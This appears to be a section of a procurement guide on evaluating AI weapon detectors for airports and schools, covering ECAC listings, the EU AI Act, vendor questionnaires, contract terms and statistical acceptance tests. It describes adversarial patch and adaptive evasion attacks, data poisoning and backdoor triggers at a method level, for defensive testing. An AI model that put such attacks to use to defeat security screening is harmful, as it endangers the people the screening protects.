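ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* describes a laboratory programme for airport security equipment. Test centres measure products against a European performance standard, and ECAC publishes the configurations that meet it. National authorities use the results to decide what their airports may install. A product must pass this evaluation before getting EU approval. The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) joined the programme in June 2025.

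ECAC's list of 28 July 2026 names two APIDS developers and describes exactly what each of them submitted.

| | SeeTrue | Smiths Detection |
|---|---|---|
| Scanners | Analogic ConneCT and Rapiscan 920CT | HI-SCAN 6040 CTiX, including the Model S |
| Software version | 41.11.0 | 20-72-11 and 20-78-41 |
| Trays | Three, by part number | Six, by part number |
| Operating concept | A document dated 17 January 2023 | A document identified only by a number |

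The result is valid only for these configurations. Even the tray matters, presumably because it appears in every scan. The listing doesn't cover software versions newer than the listed one. Buyers should therefore compare the version in the vendor's offer with the latest list, which ECAC usually updates every quarter.

The operating concept is a document describing how staff use the system. An airport that plans alarm-only viewing should ask for it, because the list doesn't show whether the evaluators assumed that a screener views every image.

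SeeTrue (2026) and Smiths Detection (2026) both announced their ECAC evaluation results as an ECAC certification and an approval. ECAC states that the evaluation "does not constitute an approval or certification", which is a matter for each national authority. SeeTrue also mentions a Dutch national certification from April 2025, which is the kind of document a buyer should request.

National practice varies by type of equipment. In September 2026, the UK updated its list of approved body scanners to reflect the latest ECAC results, according to the Department for Transport's *Security scanners (SSc) for aviation security* (2013). But the Department for Transport's *Aviation security screening approved equipment list* (2013) states that conventional X-ray equipment needs no specific approval. A British site that buys a conventional X-ray machine with detection software therefore shouldn't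 assume that a government laboratory has tested the software.

Neither ECAC's description of the programme nor its list mentions evasion attacks, poisoning or backdoors. The detailed test methods may include objects meant to fool the software, and a buyer can ask the national authority whether they do. Without that confirmation, a listing is good evidence that one configuration detects threats under ordinary conditions, but not that the product resists attacks or is free of backdoors.

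### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 15 of the AI Act covers the accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity of systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 15*, the provider must declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use and make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The provider must also take measures, "where appropriate", against tampered training data (poisoning), tampered pretrained components (such as backdoored starting weights) and inputs designed to make the model err (evasion).

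But it sets no minimum detection rate under attack and prescribes no test. European standards are supposed to supply the details, and the law presumes that a vendor who follows them complies. Most of these standards don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that only one standard for high-risk systems had appeared, on quality management.

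The word "robustness" can also cause confusion. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine learning researchers use it for resistance both to deliberate attacks and to ordinary changes in the data. Article 15 of the Act covers faults and errors in one paragraph and attacks in another, under cybersecurity. A vendor asked about robustness may in good faith give results for rain and dim light, so buyers should ask explicitly about attacks.

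Article 15 of the AI Act will not apply directly to airport equipment. The EU's basic law on aviation security, Regulation (EC) No 300/2008, belongs to a group of product laws, and the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, available on EUR-Lex, confirms that only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk systems in this group. One of these, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 102*, requires the people who write detailed EU rules on the approval and use of AI-based security equipment to take the high-risk requirements "into account". An APIDS vendor can truthfully say that Article 15 does not bind it, although later approval rules may bring in similar requirements.

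Camera-based gun detection probably won't count as high-risk either. In May 2026, the European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. In the accompanying examples, it places software that detects objects such as weapons outside the EU AI Act's law enforcement category and doesn't count it as biometric. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte points out in *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act* that the draft isn't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation.

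Emergency dispatch could be an exception, because the Act lists as high-risk any system that dispatches the police and other first responders or decides which call they answer first. The European Commission's draft examples exempt tools that only organise facts for responders or prepare a decision that people then confirm, so a gun alert that goes to a human reviewer would probably be exempt, but one that sends the police without review might not be. Even then, the high-risk rules for this category do not apply until 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products apply from 2 August 2028.

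A buyer doesn't have to wait for these dates, because a contract can impose the duties in Article 15 on any vendor. The contract should replace "where appropriate", which would make the duties easy to avoid, with a list of the attacks in the site's threat statement. It should also cover insiders explicitly, because Article 15 refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and a labelling contractor with permission to edit labels is arguably not one.

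### Rules and advice in the US and the UK

In April 2025, the US Office of Management and Budget replaced M-24-18, its 2024 memo on buying AI, with M-25-22. The new memo binds federal agencies and deals mainly with competition, performance and the government's rights over its data. A school district, or a city that runs an airport, can borrow from it but doesn't have to follow it.

The UK government's Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI, published in January 2025, is voluntary. Under the code, developers should design systems to withstand adversarial attacks and publish hashes of the model files they supply. In the same year, ETSI, a European standards body, issued TS 104 223, a technical specification based on the code. A buyer can make either document binding by naming it in the contract.

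Cybersecurity agencies from the US, the UK, Australia and New Zealand published joint guidance on AI data security in May 2025. The agencies recommend that organisations track where their data came from and use digital signatures to authenticate changes to it. Buyers can reasonably ask vendors for both.

### How US local governments ask

The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, offers its members a standard questionnaire for AI vendors, the *FactSheet for AI Systems*. Several of its questions would help someone buying a weapon detector. Vendors describe their training and test data, say whether they built on an existing open-source model, and list the conditions in which the system performs poorly. They also explain whether a customer can keep using the current model when a new one comes out.

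Despite its broad name, the robustness question covers only how the system handles outliers and whether decisions that staff overrule help to recalibrate it. A vendor could answer it fully without mentioning an attack. The second part is relevant to poisoning, because false corrections from customer sites can become false training labels. But the form presents this feedback as a way to improve the system and has no question about who checks it.

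Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, studied how vendors fill in the form. They analysed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine of them at vendors and ten at public agencies. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 (little or no relevant information) to 3. Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. On performance, 21 vendors gave no results, and 18 of them named a metric but gave no number. None of the evaluations that vendors reported used a public data set, which makes the results hard to interpret or compare.

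The form's design explains some of this. Completing it is voluntary, and the coalition puts finished forms in a searchable registry, so many vendors treat the form as advertising. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its product. The coalition's review mostly checks that the form is complete, and some agencies want little technical detail. A vendor would probably reveal more in a confidential tender with a contract at stake. The interviewed vendors sold products for tasks such as proposal evaluation and survey analysis, whereas companies that sell airport equipment are more used to official tests.

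Still, the study gives buyers good reason not to treat a completed questionnaire as evidence. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend using the form to start a conversation, and adding independent audits, pilots or system tests. A vague first answer doesn't have to disqualify a vendor. One agency employee recalled a vendor that answered as well as it could because it knew the questions weren't a "gotcha". But if an answer is still vague after two rounds of questions, the buyer should record that the vendor has no evidence.

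The researchers also found that agencies often rely on certificates such as SOC 2 or ISO standards. These can show that a company has sound basic practices, including for information security, but they don't show how a detector behaves under adversarial attack.

### Twelve questions for the vendor

The questions below belong in a confidential part of the tender, with the site's threat statement. Every answer should refer to the exact product version on offer.

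| | Question | What a full answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Which evasion attacks did you test, and who ran the tests? | Names of the attacks, tester and date; whether the tester had the model's weights |
| 2 | At our alarm threshold, how many attacked threats raised no alarm? | Counts for each class of weapon, with and without the attack |
| 3 | Did you test real objects or prints with our model of scanner or camera? | Equipment used and number of scans or videos; a clear label on results from digital images |
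| 4 | Has anyone designed an attack against your particular defence? | Methods, time spent and the attacker's best result |
| 5 | How many training images show each class of weapon, and where did they come from? | Counts by class and source, including merged images and images from customers |
| 6 | Who labelled the images, and who checked the labels? | Names of contractors; share of images labelled twice; how often the two labels differed |
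| 7 | Do decisions by staff at customer sites become training labels? | Yes or no; who reviews them first |
| 8 | Which public or purchased models did you start from? | Name, version, source and hash of each file |
| 9 | Which other companies can change your data, model or updates? | A list of companies and what each can change |
| 10 | How can we check that our site runs the tested model? | Hashes of the model, threshold and image-processing files; how to read them on site |
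| 11 | How did you look for backdoors in the finished model? | Types of trigger covered, including those that make an object vanish; how often the method flags clean models |
| 12 | What can an update change, and can we test or refuse it? | List of components; notice period; how to return to the old version |

In question 2, the buyer asks for counts because a percentage doesn't show the size of the test. A vendor who detected 19 of 20 attacked weapons and one who detected 950 of 1,000 can both claim 95%, but the smaller test is compatible with a true rate as low as about 75%.

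A school mainly concerned about false alarms should reword question 2 to ask how many harmless lookalikes, such as toys and tools, raised an alarm, and how many of those alarms the human reviewer passed on. If the school has time for only a few questions, questions 2, 3, 8 and 12 are probably the most useful. They cover performance in the school's own setting, the public models an attacker could download, and changes after the purchase.

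Question 9 often needs a follow-up, because vendors tend to think of suppliers as companies that sell them something. A maintenance firm with remote access or whoever hosts the update server can also replace a model file.

### Answers that a buyer can check

The evasive answers in the next table are real examples that Kuehnert and colleagues found in FactSheets for other kinds of AI products. The checkable answers are invented.

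| Question | Evasive answer | Checkable answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Missed threats under attack | "90% response accuracy based on internal testing" | In March, an independent laboratory scanned 300 knives with version 5.2 on your scanner model. Without an attack, 272 raised an alarm. With objects computed from our weights, 189 did. You may read the laboratory's report and speak to the testers. |
| 5. Training images | "tens of thousands of images" | We have 4,800 handgun images. We scanned 3,900 ourselves, made 700 by merging 140 gun scans into other bags, and received 200 from two airports. Choose any 50, and we will show you the full record for each. |
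| 12. Updates | "frequently" | Two or three a year. You get the version number, a list of changed files and new test results 30 days in advance. You may stay on the old version for a year. |

The checkable answer about missed threats looks worse than the evasive one, because the vendor admits that an attack cut the detection rate from 91% to 63%. If the buyer scored vendors on detection rate alone, the vendor who had tested least would win. The tender should therefore award points for the quality of the evidence first. The buyer can then compare detection rates, but only between vendors tested against similar attacks.

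A precise answer can also be false, but the buyer can check it. Suppose the vendor has no proper record for 10% of its handgun images. If the buyer picks 50 images at random, the chance that at least one lacks a proper record is over 99%. If records are missing for only 2% of the images, the chance is still 64%. The check works only if the buyer chooses the images, because a vendor could pick 50 that have proper records.

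### Contract terms

A vendor's answers in a tender describe one version of the product at one point in time. The contract has to require the vendor to keep those answers true for as long as the product is in use, so they should be attached to it as an annex.

The buyer and vendor should first agree on the buyer's right to test. Software licences may forbid customers to analyse a product or try to defeat it, so a buyer that tests without written permission could breach the contract. The permission should cover testing by the buyer and any laboratory it appoints, before acceptance and after every update. It should include tests with physical items and access to the supervised test interface that some backdoor tests need.

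If the detector and the scanner come from different companies, both companies should agree to the tests. ECAC notes that the scanner's manufacturer consented to and supported SeeTrue's evaluation. An airport should get the scanner manufacturer's consent in writing before it signs a contract for the software.

Vendors should also notify buyers of changes to the system. The National Research Council's *Configuration Management and Performance Verification of Explosives-Detection Systems* (1998) warned that changes to hardware, software or firmware can alter how well explosives detectors perform. TSA's test and evaluation guidebook has a section on how much retesting to do after a system change. For a trained detector, "change" should include new weights, training data, thresholds, image processing and rules for combining video frames, because a vendor might otherwise regard some of these as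 routine maintenance.

Products on ECAC's list can change quickly. In April 2026, the Smiths Detection entry had one software version and three trays. By the end of July, it had two software versions, six trays and a second variant of the scanner. ECAC marked a change dated 20 May as "not-affecting detection", but didn't mention resistance to attack in the note.

An update can make a product much easier to fool without lowering its ordinary detection rate. PBCAT, the form of adversarial training described earlier, slightly lowered one detector's average precision on ordinary photographs but doubled it under a patch attack. If a vendor left out such training in an update, an ordinary test would show a slight improvement. The contract should require the vendor to repeat both its attack tests and its ordinary tests before each update. A notice period of 30 days would give most buyers time to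 read the results, and the buyer should be able to refuse the update or return to the previous version.

An urgent security fix may have to be installed sooner. The contract can allow this if the vendor explains the reason the same day and supplies the test results afterwards. It should define "urgent fix" narrowly, for example as a fix for a weakness that someone is already exploiting.

The vendor should keep provenance records for as long as any customer uses the model, and for a few years afterwards. Investigators may need them long after training, because a backdoor does no visible harm until someone uses the trigger. Buyers need the right to inspect a sample of the records and a way to get the rest if the vendor goes out of business, but few need their own copy of the training data. An independent company can hold a sealed copy of the records and release it only in circumstances listed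 in the contract.

Besides break-ins at the buyer's own site, the vendor should report stolen weights, suspected tampering with data or labels, unauthorised access to the update server, and any newly discovered method that defeats the detector. This should include incidents and discoveries at other customers' sites, because many sites run the same model. An airport that learns within 24 hours that the weights have leaked can go back to having screeners view every image until the vendor has a fix. If the airport learns of the leak from a quarterly report, three months of bags may already have gone through under alarm-only viewing.

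Buyers should also report suspicious events to the vendor. The contract should name one contact on each side and a secure channel, so that nobody describes a working attack in an ordinary support ticket.

Remedies work best when they depend on something both sides can measure. The contract can set a minimum detection rate for each class of weapon in an agreed attack test, and state what happens if the product falls below it. The usual sequence would be a deadline for a fix, then a lower price, then the right to cancel with a refund. A promise that "the system cannot be fooled" gives the buyer little protection, because no vendor can keep it and a court would struggle to decide what it means.

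The vendor should also pay for temporary measures while it works on the fix. At the invented airport with 10,000 bags a day, the software clears about 9,500 of them. If screeners had to view all those images again at ten seconds each, the airport would need about 26 extra staff hours a day. Without a clause on these costs, the airport would have a strong financial reason to continue alarm-only viewing before the flaw was fixed.

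### Vendors' objections

The vendors Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed had understandable reasons for saying little. They worried that competitors would learn their methods, which one vendor called "our edge". They also expected anything they wrote to a US public agency to become public under freedom of information law. A vendor of weapon detection software could also argue that disclosing its test results would help an attacker.

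One workable reply is to split the documents into a public part and a confidential annex. The public part can state the product version, the kinds of attack tested and who ran the tests. Detection rates, supplier names and training details can go in the annex. A public buyer should first ask its lawyers which exemptions apply to trade secrets and security information, so that it doesn't promise secrecy it can't legally keep.

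Buyers also need less sensitive detail than vendors may fear. They need to know how many knives the adversarial objects hid from the detector, but not the design of those objects, which the vendor and the tester can keep to themselves.

A trusted third party can test the product without passing on the vendor's secrets. The arrangement could work as follows:

1. The buyer chooses the laboratory, or asks the national authority to suggest one. The vendor may object only to a competitor or to a laboratory that can't protect the material.
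2. The buyer and the laboratory agree on the attacks, based on the threat statement.
3. The vendor gives the laboratory the weights and a description of its defences under a confidentiality agreement.
4. The laboratory attacks the product and sends the full results to the vendor, who can use them to fix weaknesses.
5. The buyer receives a short statement with the product version, the hashes of the tested files, the types of attack, the time spent, and the number of threats detected and missed in each class.

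Airport vendors already accept something similar in ECAC's programme, which tests their products in laboratories and publishes the configurations that meet the standard, but not their detection rates. Vendors who take part can hardly argue that confidential testing is impossible, though they may reasonably object to giving their model weights to a laboratory with weak security.

A vendor who pays for a test and picks the laboratory has some influence over how hard the laboratory tries. If the vendor already has a report from a laboratory it chose, the buyer should ask who selected the attacks and whether the vendor could stop a bad result from being published. Such a report can still be useful, particularly if the laboratory found weaknesses and the vendor fixed them.

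Small vendors can fairly object to the cost of a special test, and small buyers rarely have the bargaining power to demand one. Buyers can share a test instead. If 40 school districts use the same product version, a €50,000 test would cost each of them €1,250. Kuehnert and colleagues suggest that the GovAI Coalition could help governments share their experiences as purchasers, and this could naturally extend to sharing test reports. The contract has to allow sharing, because a confidentiality clause could otherwise prevent one district from showing the report to another.

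Some vendors can't answer a question because they don't have the information. Several vendors in the study had built on another company's model and had no access to its training data. For high-risk systems, the amended AI Act requires a provider and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs, according to EUR-Lex. But the rule exempts most components that anyone can download under a free and open-source licence. The exemption could cover many public detectors, and their publishers have little reason to answer a vendor's questions.

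A vendor in this position can still name the model, give the hash of the file it downloaded and test the finished product. It can also describe how much it retrained the model, although retraining doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. If it can't identify the original file, it has no provenance record for a component that could contain a backdoor, and a buyer has good reason to prefer a competitor that has one.

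## Testing a vendor's claims before acceptance

A buyer whose contract includes the right to test can check most of a vendor's claims with its own staff. The staff can count misses and false alarms on site, test in harder conditions, try known attacks and follow each alarm through to the response. Testing with an attack designed to beat the vendor's particular defence usually requires a laboratory.

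Buyers have no standard attack test to copy. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection* (Winter, Martini and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers use different data, measures of success and limits on the attacker, so their results are nearly impossible to compare. Buyers therefore have to write their own test plan, and should set the pass marks before the first trial.

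### Safe and fair conditions

Because these tests bring realistic weapons into a public building, only staff with written authorisation should handle the items, and every item should be inert. A replica that is good enough for a camera may look nothing like a weapon in an X-ray image, so the laboratory or the aviation authority should confirm that each item is a fair substitute. A school should test when pupils are away, tell the police and the vendor's monitoring centre the exact hours in advance, and name one person who can stop the test.

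The buyer should also protect the test results by numbering the copies and limiting who can read them. If a laboratory makes objects or prints for an attack, it should keep custody of them and take them away afterwards.

Blind testing makes results more objective. NIST (2014) recommended adding it to two image-quality standards for cargo and vehicle scanners. At a checkpoint, one person could pack the bags and keep a sealed list of their contents. Someone who hasn't seen the list would then run the lane and record the alarms. The vendor's engineers may watch but shouldn't touch the settings.

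### Fix the version and threshold

The tester runs the tests in order of cost, starting with the cheapest, and the early ones provide the baseline for the later ones. Before the first trial, the tester records the product version, the alarm threshold, the rule for combining video frames, and the hashes of the model and settings files. These should all match the vendor's offer, and the tester checks them again at the end of each day.

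The scanner's image quality also matters, because a poor image could lower the detection rate even if there is nothing wrong with the software. A standard for CT security scanners sets out ways to measure image quality. According to GlobalSpec, a factory acceptance test could use them to show whether the unit for sale matches the one the regulator approved.

### Measure normal performance

The first measurements should use scenes from the buyer's own site that the vendor has never seen. An airport would use bags packed like those of its passengers, in its own trays, and a school would use its own cameras, corridors and lighting. Testers put an inert weapon in some scenes, leave the others harmless and run all the scenes in random order, so that changing the detection threshold halfway through would affect both misses and false alarms.

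Besides counting misses, the tester should record whether the alarm box was on the weapon. If the box marks a laptop instead, a screener may examine the laptop, find nothing wrong and clear the bag. The results should include two detection rates, one for any alarm and one for an alarm on the weapon. The gap between them may widen under attack, since attacks like X-Adv can create false boxes.

### Add ordinary stress

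Buyers test the product with clutter, poor light and awkward angles before they try any adversarial attack. RAND's *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* notes that other methods are often cheaper, more practical and more effective than adversarial attacks. A buyer that finds a serious weakness at this stage can send the product back without paying for the later tests.

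Adding more prohibited items to a bag is a poor stress test. In the benchmark by Isaac-Medina and colleagues, the mAP of Cascade R-CNN was 0.827 on images with one prohibited item and 0.848 on images with several, but 0.633 on images with deliberately hidden items. Scores for individual classes changed much more. AP for batons fell from 0.985 on the one-item images to 0.357 on the hidden ones, while AP for guns rose from 0.158 to 0.655. Hiding a gun surely doesn't make it easier to find, so the sets of images must differ in other ways. The figures still show why testers need to try every class of weapon in every condition. They should also include small items, since the objects the detectors missed tended to be smaller than average.

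Camera tests should include the site's darkest hour, its longest useful distance and people partly turned away from the camera. Each condition needs its own baseline test without an attack.

### Run known attacks

The buyer chooses the attacks from its threat statement. Testers then run three versions of each scene: one with nothing added, one with a plain object or print of the same size, and one with the attack. The difference in results between the last two shows how much the optimised design contributes beyond covering part of the scene.

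Camera angle and lighting can decide whether a defence passes a test. Zheng and colleagues found that patch defences did worst when the camera was within 30 degrees of facing the patch head-on, where average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. Defences worked better in bright light, and attacks weakened with distance. A vendor who demonstrates a defence from the side, in a bright room, is therefore showing it at its best. The study used only 18 frames for each of 30 patches, so it is a better guide to which conditions to test than to how large the effects will be at a particular site.

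People rarely walk past a camera the same way twice, so the screen-based test in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* replaces them with life-size cardboard cut-outs. The buyer should still repeat some trials with a real person and a printed patch.

Winter and colleagues list false objects, wrong labels and slower processing as possible effects of an attack, as well as misses. The tester should therefore time each alarm, because an alarm that comes after the bag has left the lane may be no better than a miss.

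An attack may fail because it was faulty. HEART's *Patch Attack*, a guide to an open-source library of attacks, lists possible causes including incompatible data, a patch of the wrong size or in the wrong place, and a change in lighting. Testers can rule out most of these by first running the attack on an unprotected public detector in the same scenes. If that detector also finds every weapon, testers learn nothing about the vendor's defence from the attack's failure.

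An attack that works against one detector may fail against another. Winter and colleagues found that modern attacks on whole digital images transferred poorly to transformer-based detectors such as DINO. A vendor's transformer-based detector may therefore resist every attack developed on other models and still be vulnerable to one computed from its own weights.

### Run an adaptive attack

For this stage, a laboratory receives the model's weights and a description of the defence, and looks for an attack that defeats both the model and the defence. No search can prove that a better attack doesn't exist, so the plan should limit the working days and computing time. The laboratory can report its best result at several points, for example after two, five and ten days. If the number of misses was still rising on the tenth day, an attacker with more time would probably do better. RAND recommends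 estimating what an attack would cost an adversary, and the buyer can compare this cost with the budget in its threat statement.

The laboratory should start with digital images, where a trial costs almost nothing, then build the best attack and try it on the type of scanner or camera the site uses. It should report both results. If an attack hides 80% of weapons in digital images but only 20% in real scans, the 20% figure is closer to today's risk, while the 80% figure shows how much the site depends on the attack being hard to carry out.

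### Test the whole alarm process

A correct alarm is useful only if people act on it. Suppose the software, when under attack, detects 85% of weapons, the screener confirms 90% of those alarms, and staff at the recheck station find the weapon in 95% of the bags they receive. The lane then stops about 73% of the weapons. Testers can measure this figure directly by sending inert weapons through the lane and counting how many are stopped. The screeners should not know which bags are part of the test.

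In a school, the tester should measure the time from the first clear view of the weapon to when a responsible person receives the alert. Someone walking at 1.4 metres a second covers 42 metres in 30 seconds, so a slow review can send staff to the wrong corridor. The tester should also run the same test with harmless lookalikes to count how many false alarms the reviewer passes on.

Testers can disconnect one camera or stop the software without telling the operators, to see whether anyone notices the loss of service. If nobody notices until the next morning, the site needs a better fault warning, however well the system detects threats.

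### What each level of access allows

DARPA, the US military's research agency, has a programme called SABER that tests military AI by attacking it. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) lists four levels of access for the attackers: white-box, gray-box, black-box and hidden-box. Gray-box usually means partial knowledge, such as the type of network but not its weights. Hidden-box presumably means that the attackers can't even send the system test inputs. A civilian buyer can divide access in a similar way.

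| What the tester can use | Tests this allows | Who can run them |
|---|---|---|
| The installed product, with alarms only | Normal performance, ordinary stress, attacks made on other models, the whole alarm process | The buyer's staff, with attack objects from a laboratory |
| An interface that accepts digital images and returns scores | Thousands of images a day, attacks that improve by trial and error, some backdoor tests | A technical team |
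| The type of network and any public model the vendor started from | Attacks computed on a similar model, which are more likely to transfer | A laboratory |
| Weights, image processing and a description of the defence | An adaptive attack, a search for triggers | A specialist laboratory under a confidentiality agreement |

An airport that plans alarm-only viewing should hire a laboratory to test the system, because no one will see the image of a weapon that an attack hides from the software. A laboratory also makes sense if the vendor will not share its model's weights with the buyer, or if the buyer has no staff who may legally handle the test items. A single school will rarely need its own adaptive test. It can ask for a report that other buyers have paid for, and spend its own time testing distances, lighting and the human review.

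### How many trials a test needs

A perfect score in a small test proves little. Suppose the software detects every weapon in *n* independent trials. The highest miss rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, known as the 95% upper bound, is

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a detector misses nothing in *n* trials, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is the rate at which a run of *n* trials without a miss would happen only 5% of the time. The bound is about 14% after 20 trials, 4.9% after 60 and 1.0% after 300. For larger tests, 3 divided by *n* gives nearly the same answer.

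Trials are independent only if one result doesn't help to predict the next. Ten scans of the same pistol in the same bag will mostly give the same result, so they provide little more evidence than one scan. The table shows how much this matters if testers scan each object ten times.

| Scans without a miss | Upper bound if all scans are independent | Upper bound if the ten scans of each object always agree |
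|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14% | 78% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 39% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 9.5% |

The truth usually lies between the two columns. Testers should therefore vary the weapon, the bag and its contents instead of sending the same bag through again. Each walk past a camera counts as one trial, however many frames the software analyses.

Two example runs in HEART's documentation show how much results can vary in small tests. The same type of attack on the same image classifier lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points in a run with 50 images and by 6 points in a run with 100.

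A plan that allows no misses can also reject good products. To show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 10%, a buyer can allow no misses in 29 trials, one in 46, two in 61 or 12 in 200. A product with a true miss rate of 5% would pass the 29-trial test 23% of the time and the 200-trial test about 80% of the time, so a vendor with a good product should prefer the larger test. At three minutes per bag, 200 trials take ten hours of lane time for each class of weapon.

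### Averages and worst cases

A defence's average result predicts its performance in use only if attacks and conditions occur in the same proportions as in the test, but an attacker picks the combination that works best. The three best patch defences in the comparison by Zheng and colleagues had almost the same average results, but their worst results were up to 15 percentage points apart. The test report should therefore give the worst result for each class of weapon beside the average.

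However, the worst result among many conditions is partly due to chance. Suppose a product misses 10% of weapons in every condition, and testers run 20 trials in each of 12 conditions. There is a 41% chance that at least one condition will show five or more misses, a measured miss rate of at least 25%. Testers should therefore repeat the worst condition with new scenes and a larger sample, and base the decision on the repeat test.

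### A paired test with numbers

The fairest way to measure the effect of an attack is to run the same scenes with and without it. In a made-up example, testers prepare 200 different scenes, each with an inert weapon. The product misses 8 weapons when the scenes include a plain object and 30 when they include the attack object instead.

| | Detected under attack | Missed under attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
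| Detected without the attack | 166 | 26 | 192 |
| Missed without the attack | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 170 | 30 | 200 |

The miss rate rose from 4% to 15%. To check that chance didn't cause the rise, the tester can use an exact paired test, known as the exact McNemar test:

1. Leave out the 170 scenes in which the result was the same both times. They don't show whether the attack made things better or worse.
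2. Take the 30 scenes that changed. The attack turned 26 detections into misses and 4 misses into detections.
3. Assume that the attack has no effect. Each changed scene was then equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss.
4. Calculate the chance of 26 or more heads in 30 tosses. Of the 1,073,741,824 possible sequences, 31,931 have that many heads, so the chance is about 0.00003, or one in 34,000.

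Chance is therefore a very poor explanation for the increase. Testing for a change in either direction would double the p-value to 0.00006. The increase of 11 percentage points has an approximate 95% confidence interval of 6 to 16 points.

This result shows that the attack works, but not whether the product is acceptable. Suppose the contract required the test to show, with 95% confidence, that the product misses fewer than 15% of weapons under attack. With 200 trials, this allows at most 21 misses. The product had 30, so the test report records a fail, along with the number of misses and the limit.

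If the buyer had instead set the limit at 20%, the pass mark would have been 30 misses and the product would have narrowly passed. Anyone who chose between those limits after seeing the result could decide whether the product passed. The contract should state the number of trials and the largest acceptable number of misses, to avoid later disputes about statistics.

A small test can also make a harmful attack look harmless. If, across 20 scenes with one weapon each, an attack made the detector miss 3 weapons it had caught before and catch none it had missed, the miss rate would rise by 15 points. But if the attack had no real effect and three results changed by chance, all three would be new misses one time in eight. The vendor could correctly call the increase "not statistically significant", and the buyer should reply that the test was too small to show that the product is safe.

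### Limits for misses and false alarms together

A defence that raises an alarm on every bag would pass any test that counts only misses. Buyers therefore have to apply the limits on misses and false alarms together, to the same version of the defence at the same threshold. Defense Daily's *DHS Issues RFP for Design of Test Standards Services for Airport Checkpoints* describes a US government tender for test materials that imitate passengers' ordinary belongings, so that laboratories could measure detection and false alarms at the same time.

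The table shows possible pass marks for the invented airport. Each one demonstrates its limit with 95% confidence.

| Requirement | Trials | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10% of weapons missed without an attack | 200 for each class of weapon | At most 12 misses |
| Fewer than 15% of weapons missed under attack | 200 for each class of weapon and each attack | At most 21 misses |
| False alarms on fewer than 5% of harmless bags | 2,000 ordinary bags | At most 83 alarms |

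The product in the paired test would meet the first requirement but fail the second. A defence that alarmed on everything would score perfectly on the first two but fail the third by raising 2,000 alarms.

Some harmless bags should contain the plain objects from the attack tests. Otherwise, a vendor could pass with software that raises an alarm for any unusual object. Such software might raise few false alarms on ordinary bags but cause long queues in the holiday season. The bags with these objects need their own false-alarm limit, which can be higher than 5% because such bags are less common.

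A school can measure false alarms by running the system for a few weeks with alerts sent only to the test team. After 30 days without a false alarm, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is 0.1 a day, or about one every ten days. To show that false alarms occur less than once a week, the school would need at least 21 days without one. The test should include days with sports equipment, theatre props or building work, if those are normal at the school.

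The plan also needs a rule for repeating a failed test. A product that only just reaches the permitted miss rate has up to a 5% chance of passing each time. Over ten attempts, its chance of passing at least once could reach 40%. One repeat with new scenes after a documented fix is reasonable, and the report should include both results.

### How tests can mislead

A vendor who receives the test patterns in advance can train the product to recognise them without making it any better against other attacks. The buyer can tell the vendor which types of attack to expect, but should keep the samples secret. Public collections of attack images have the same weakness. Zheng and colleagues published their patched images partly so that developers could train defences on them, and report that this improved existing defences by about 15%. A good score on those images may therefore show only that the vendor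 trained the product on them.

If a vendor's report gives mean average precision (mAP) as a detection rate, the buyer should accept only counts of threats, alarms and misses for each class. Winter and colleagues mention an attack that only shifts the detector's boxes, which can lower mAP without preventing any alarms.

A vendor may lower the detection threshold for the attack test and raise it again for the queue-time test. The daily check of the settings file and the random order of harmless and dangerous scenes protect against this.

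A weak attack, such as one that stops early, uses the wrong patch size or doesn't account for the defence, will make almost any product look good. LGS, one of the patch finders described earlier, looked strong only against patches that weren't designed to evade it. The tester should show that the attack defeats an unprotected detector and that a larger patch or a longer search causes more misses. If strengthening the attack makes no difference, the attack is probably faulty.

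**The test was only a simulation.** DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) warns that most demonstrations of attacks take place in laboratories where researchers control the data and can see inside the model. The results may not carry over to real operations. A simulated attack is often stronger than a real one, but it may be weaker if the simulation leaves out something the attacker could exploit, such as the scanner's own image processing. Simulation is a cheap way to choose which attacks to build, but the pass marks should apply to real scans and video.

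### Why a clean test cannot rule out a backdoor

The upper bounds above apply only to scenes like those in the test. After 300 trials without a miss, a buyer can say that the product probably misses fewer than 1% of similar weapons in similar bags. The test included no bags that contain a trigger, so it did not measure how often the product misses weapons in them.

Running more trials hardly helps. The trigger in the earlier example appears by chance in one bag in 100,000, so testers would need about 300,000 bags with weapons for a 95% chance of including it at least once. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs by chance.

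Attack tests don't fill this gap. They may reveal a trigger by chance during the search for changes that fool the detector, but a product can resist every evasion attack in the plan and still have a backdoor. The acceptance report should therefore include "no backdoor found" only if someone ran a backdoor scan, and should list the trigger types the scan covered. Otherwise the entry should be "not tested", and the buyer has to rely on provenance records and control over updates.

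### Open test tools

Several free tools can run the digital part of these tests, but most need access to the model or at least an interface to it. None of them replaces testing with an inert weapon in a real bag.

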